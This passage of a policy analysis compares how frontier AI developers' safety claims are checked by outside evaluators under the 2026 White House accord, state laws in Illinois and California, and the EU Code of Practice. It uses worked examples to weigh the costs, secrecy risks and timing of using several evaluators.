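On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, outside assessments and board oversight, but adds no new regulation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

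The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Although that wording is singular, the next commitment refers to "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", so the drafters probably didn't mean to fix a number. OpenAI linked its agreements with four evaluators to the accord.

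The companies choose their own evaluators. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single way of testing. The evaluator reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems. Reporting to the board is useful because it can delay a release, which the public can't do. But the accord's commitments on evaluation don't require anyone to publish anything, so outsiders might never learn about a bad report.

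A company couldn't easily use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if the federal one requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits. The accord has no rules on how companies pay evaluators or on publication.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals more directly with testing the models themselves. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. If they found none, they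 must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the evaluators, and the EU's AI Office receives the developer's report on the model along with any available reports from outsiders.

The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator may matter a great deal, since so few organisations can do the work. The Illinois act has no such exception, though developers there face the same shortage. It doesn't require audits until 2028, but Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that it "describes a profession that does not exist".

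### What researchers and evaluators propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much a given audit proves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this level as the peak of existing practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, auditors have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends that the leading developers aim for this level soon. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

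The levels measure how deeply an auditor looks, so two first-level audits do not amount to a second-level one. Both auditors would still depend on the same statements from the company. METR's current access at Anthropic probably goes beyond the first level.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Where no single organisation has all the necessary expertise, several could form a consortium. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get some of this work, but the safeguards would restrict them too.

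Homewood and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of reviewer. In their minimal version, one of the four big accounting firms does the whole review. A more ambitious version adds an evaluation firm such as METR or Apollo, and the most comprehensive one pairs the accounting firm with subject specialists. Accountants have long experience of testing whether a company follows its procedures, but they may not recognise a weak test of a model. Illinois would allow such a team, since an auditor there may show its competence through experience of contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Readers would still get only one opinion on each question if the accountants handled the procedures and the evaluators handled the models.

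Other proposals concern the terms of each evaluation. Apollo wants evaluators to report on specific claims, which would let readers see whether two evaluators disagree about the same claim. This is much harder when each publishes general impressions of a company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. A developer could meet these conditions, or the reporting terms that METR proposed in October, with one evaluator or several.

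The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | How many evaluators? | Who appoints and pays? | Who gets the full report? | What does the public get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | One "third party" each year | The developer | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Any number, including none | The developer, if it wants a designated auditor | No rule | The state's criteria for auditors |
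| California AB 1405 | No number | No rule on who appoints; the audited company may pay | The audited company | A register of auditors |
| EU Code of Practice | At least one, with exceptions | The developer appoints | The AI Office gets reports that are available | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks |
| White House accord | "An" auditor or evaluator, but probably more if the company wishes | The developer appoints | A committee of the developer's board | No duty to publish |
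| Brundage and colleagues | One organisation or a consortium | The developer, on standard terms, until someone finds a better way to pay | The board, executives and sometimes regulators | A summary or redacted report |
| Homewood and colleagues | One firm or a mixed team | The developer | Usually the board and management | Anything from an acknowledgement to a summary report |

In every row the developer can choose its evaluator, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a serious weakness. Most of the rules that mention pay forbid developers to make it depend on the results, but evaluators can still hope for another contract.

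When the officials who enforce the Illinois act ask for the auditor's report, the developer may give them a redacted version. The act also exempts any unredacted version the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but the act does not explicitly give the auditor a right to dispute them, which METR has at Anthropic.

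### When evaluators disagree

Neither the Illinois audit rules nor the California laws contain a procedure for conflicting findings. Under the accord, both reports would presumably go to the same board committee, which could decide between them or ask for more work. The companies also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and could agree on a procedure at those meetings.

The purpose of a second evaluator depends on the procedure chosen. In a hypothetical example, two evaluators each detect 80% of serious hazards and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless models, and their errors are unrelated.

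| What triggers action | Hazards that lead to action | False alarms that lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| The only evaluator warns | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two evaluators warns | 96% | 10% |
| Both evaluators warn | 64% | 0.25% |

If a developer can follow whichever report it prefers, it will act only when both evaluators warn. Adding the second evaluator then reduces the share of hazards that lead to action from 80% to 64%. A developer that hires two evaluators should therefore commit beforehand to what it will do if only one objects, such as delaying the release until the two have compared their evidence. These rules also don't require evaluators to file their reports at the same time.

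AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their audit, including material gaps in the evidence, systems or access they had. If one auditor approved a company's monitoring and another found many weaknesses in it, these descriptions might show that the first had never seen the relevant code.

### Secrecy and other costs to the developer

Developers have good reasons to limit how many people have inside access to their systems. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Knowledge of how a company trains its models is easier to take than the weights, and could help a rival or a hostile government. Evaluators also learn where the developer's defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count isn't limited to evaluators,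 so it is evidence that the danger exists, but not of how large it is for AI evaluation.

Each additional evaluator adds a risk of leaks. Suppose each organisation that sees a developer's secrets has a 2% chance of leaking them in a year. With one evaluator, the chance of a leak is 2%. With four that all see everything, it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. If each of the four sees a different quarter of the secrets, the chance of at least one leak is still about 8%, but each leak reveals only a quarter as much, so the expected loss is about the same as with one evaluator who sees everything. On this simple reckoning, replicating the evaluation increases the expected loss from leaks, while dividing its scope does not.

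The developer may also respond to the extra risk by telling each evaluator less. If it accepts at most a 2% risk to any secret, it can show each secret to only one evaluator. It could then admit four evaluators and truthfully announce that it had quadrupled outside scrutiny, although no two of them could check the same evidence.

A leak is harder to trace when several organisations hold the same document, and an evaluator who expects to escape blame may be less careful. Homewood and colleagues suggest logging which files each reviewer reads, limiting access to what each reviewer's task requires, and using supervised reading rooms. Illinois allows similar precautions, including review on the developer's premises and limits on taking notes. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, or have AI systems summarise what outsiders can't read directly.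 If several evaluators relied on the same AI summary, though, any mistake in it would mislead them all.

The extra risk also depends on how many people already know the secret. Adding six evaluators increases the number of readers by 2% if 300 employees can already read a document, but by 60% if only ten can. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold a few especially sensitive subjects while sharing most of the rest. Evaluators can also make a company more secure, as METR and Redwood Research did when they found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

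Staff time is the other large cost. Employees answer questions and sit for interviews, lawyers review documents, and senior managers negotiate terms. Some of this work takes as long for a small review as for a large one, and it has to be repeated for each additional organisation. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may be too expensive for smaller companies, and suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers. They also worry that employees will censor themselves, but cite evidence that some people tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers, so those conversations would be among the last things to cut to save time.

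### Five ways to arrange the work

The next table shows how the time required varies with the design. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer makes four safety claims, an evaluation team needs six weeks to examine each one, and every new team first spends four weeks learning the company's systems.

| Design | Closest rules, proposals or practice | Evaluators' work | Who sees the secrets? | Time until the last report |
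|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated evaluator | METR at Anthropic; the Illinois audit, if the developer keeps the same auditor | 28 team-weeks, then 24 in later rounds | One organisation sees the evidence for all four claims | 28 weeks |
| Four evaluators, one claim each | OpenAI's agreements; Homewood's mixed teams; Brundage's consortia | 40 team-weeks | Four organisations each see the evidence for one claim | 10 weeks |
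| Four evaluators on the same claim | No rule here requires it, though the accord and the EU Code leave room for it | 40 team-weeks for that claim alone | Four organisations see the same evidence | 10 weeks |
| One lead evaluator, and a second that checks one claim | The unannounced checks in Gujarat; more loosely, Brundage's "auditor of auditors" | 38 team-weeks | One organisation sees everything, and another sees the evidence for one claim | 34 weeks |
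| A public body assigns the evaluator | Proposals for a federal evaluation before release; California's designation scheme goes part of the way | 28 team-weeks for one evaluator, plus officials' time | The evaluator, and perhaps the public body | 28 weeks, plus the time to choose |

A dedicated evaluator looks slow here because one team examines the claims one at a time. It could finish in ten weeks by sending four teams at once, but all four would have to learn the systems. The developer also doesn't need to hold back a release for the whole 28 weeks, because an evaluator that is always there can examine monitoring and training while the developer is still building the model, and leave only the final tests for the end. SecureBio did not have this advantage when it was given four business days to test GPT-6 Astra.

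Dividing the claims among four teams saves the evaluators time and limits how many secrets each team sees, but the developer has to support four teams at once. If all four teams examine the same claim, the same few employees may have to answer the same questions four times. That takes almost as much of their patience as examining four claims would, and it leaves the other three claims unchecked. Having every team examine all four claims would take 112 team-weeks and let four organisations see everything. A developer would probably agree to have four teams examine the same claim only if that claim could decide whether it releases a model.

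A second evaluator who checks one claim adds ten team-weeks to the dedicated evaluator's 28, but only six weeks to the schedule, because it can learn the systems while the dedicated evaluator is working. The dedicated evaluator must not know in advance which claim the second will check, and the developer must keep the transcripts and checkpoints for all four claims until the second has chosen. Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" would inspect the evaluators' work. They have in mind a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors, and it would have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could make all auditors more careful without re-examining every company's claims, and it would need access to secrets only during inspections.

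Having a public body assign evaluators is the only one of the five designs that would by itself end the developer's control over appointment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year and developers released fifteen models, five would be released without an evaluation. A deadline would also give developers a reason to supply information slowly, unless the deadline period began only once CAISI had the information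 it needed.

The same framework assumes that private assessors will carry out other assessments. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run service could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry. It would be more independent of the developers, but a government that wants its country to lead in AI, or that buys the models for its own use, has its own interest in the result.

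A public evaluator might not tell the public much either. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others a framework for evaluating models, but did not release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. The administration may have had national security reasons, but the public would have to take officials' conclusions on trust if it could not read the standard they used.
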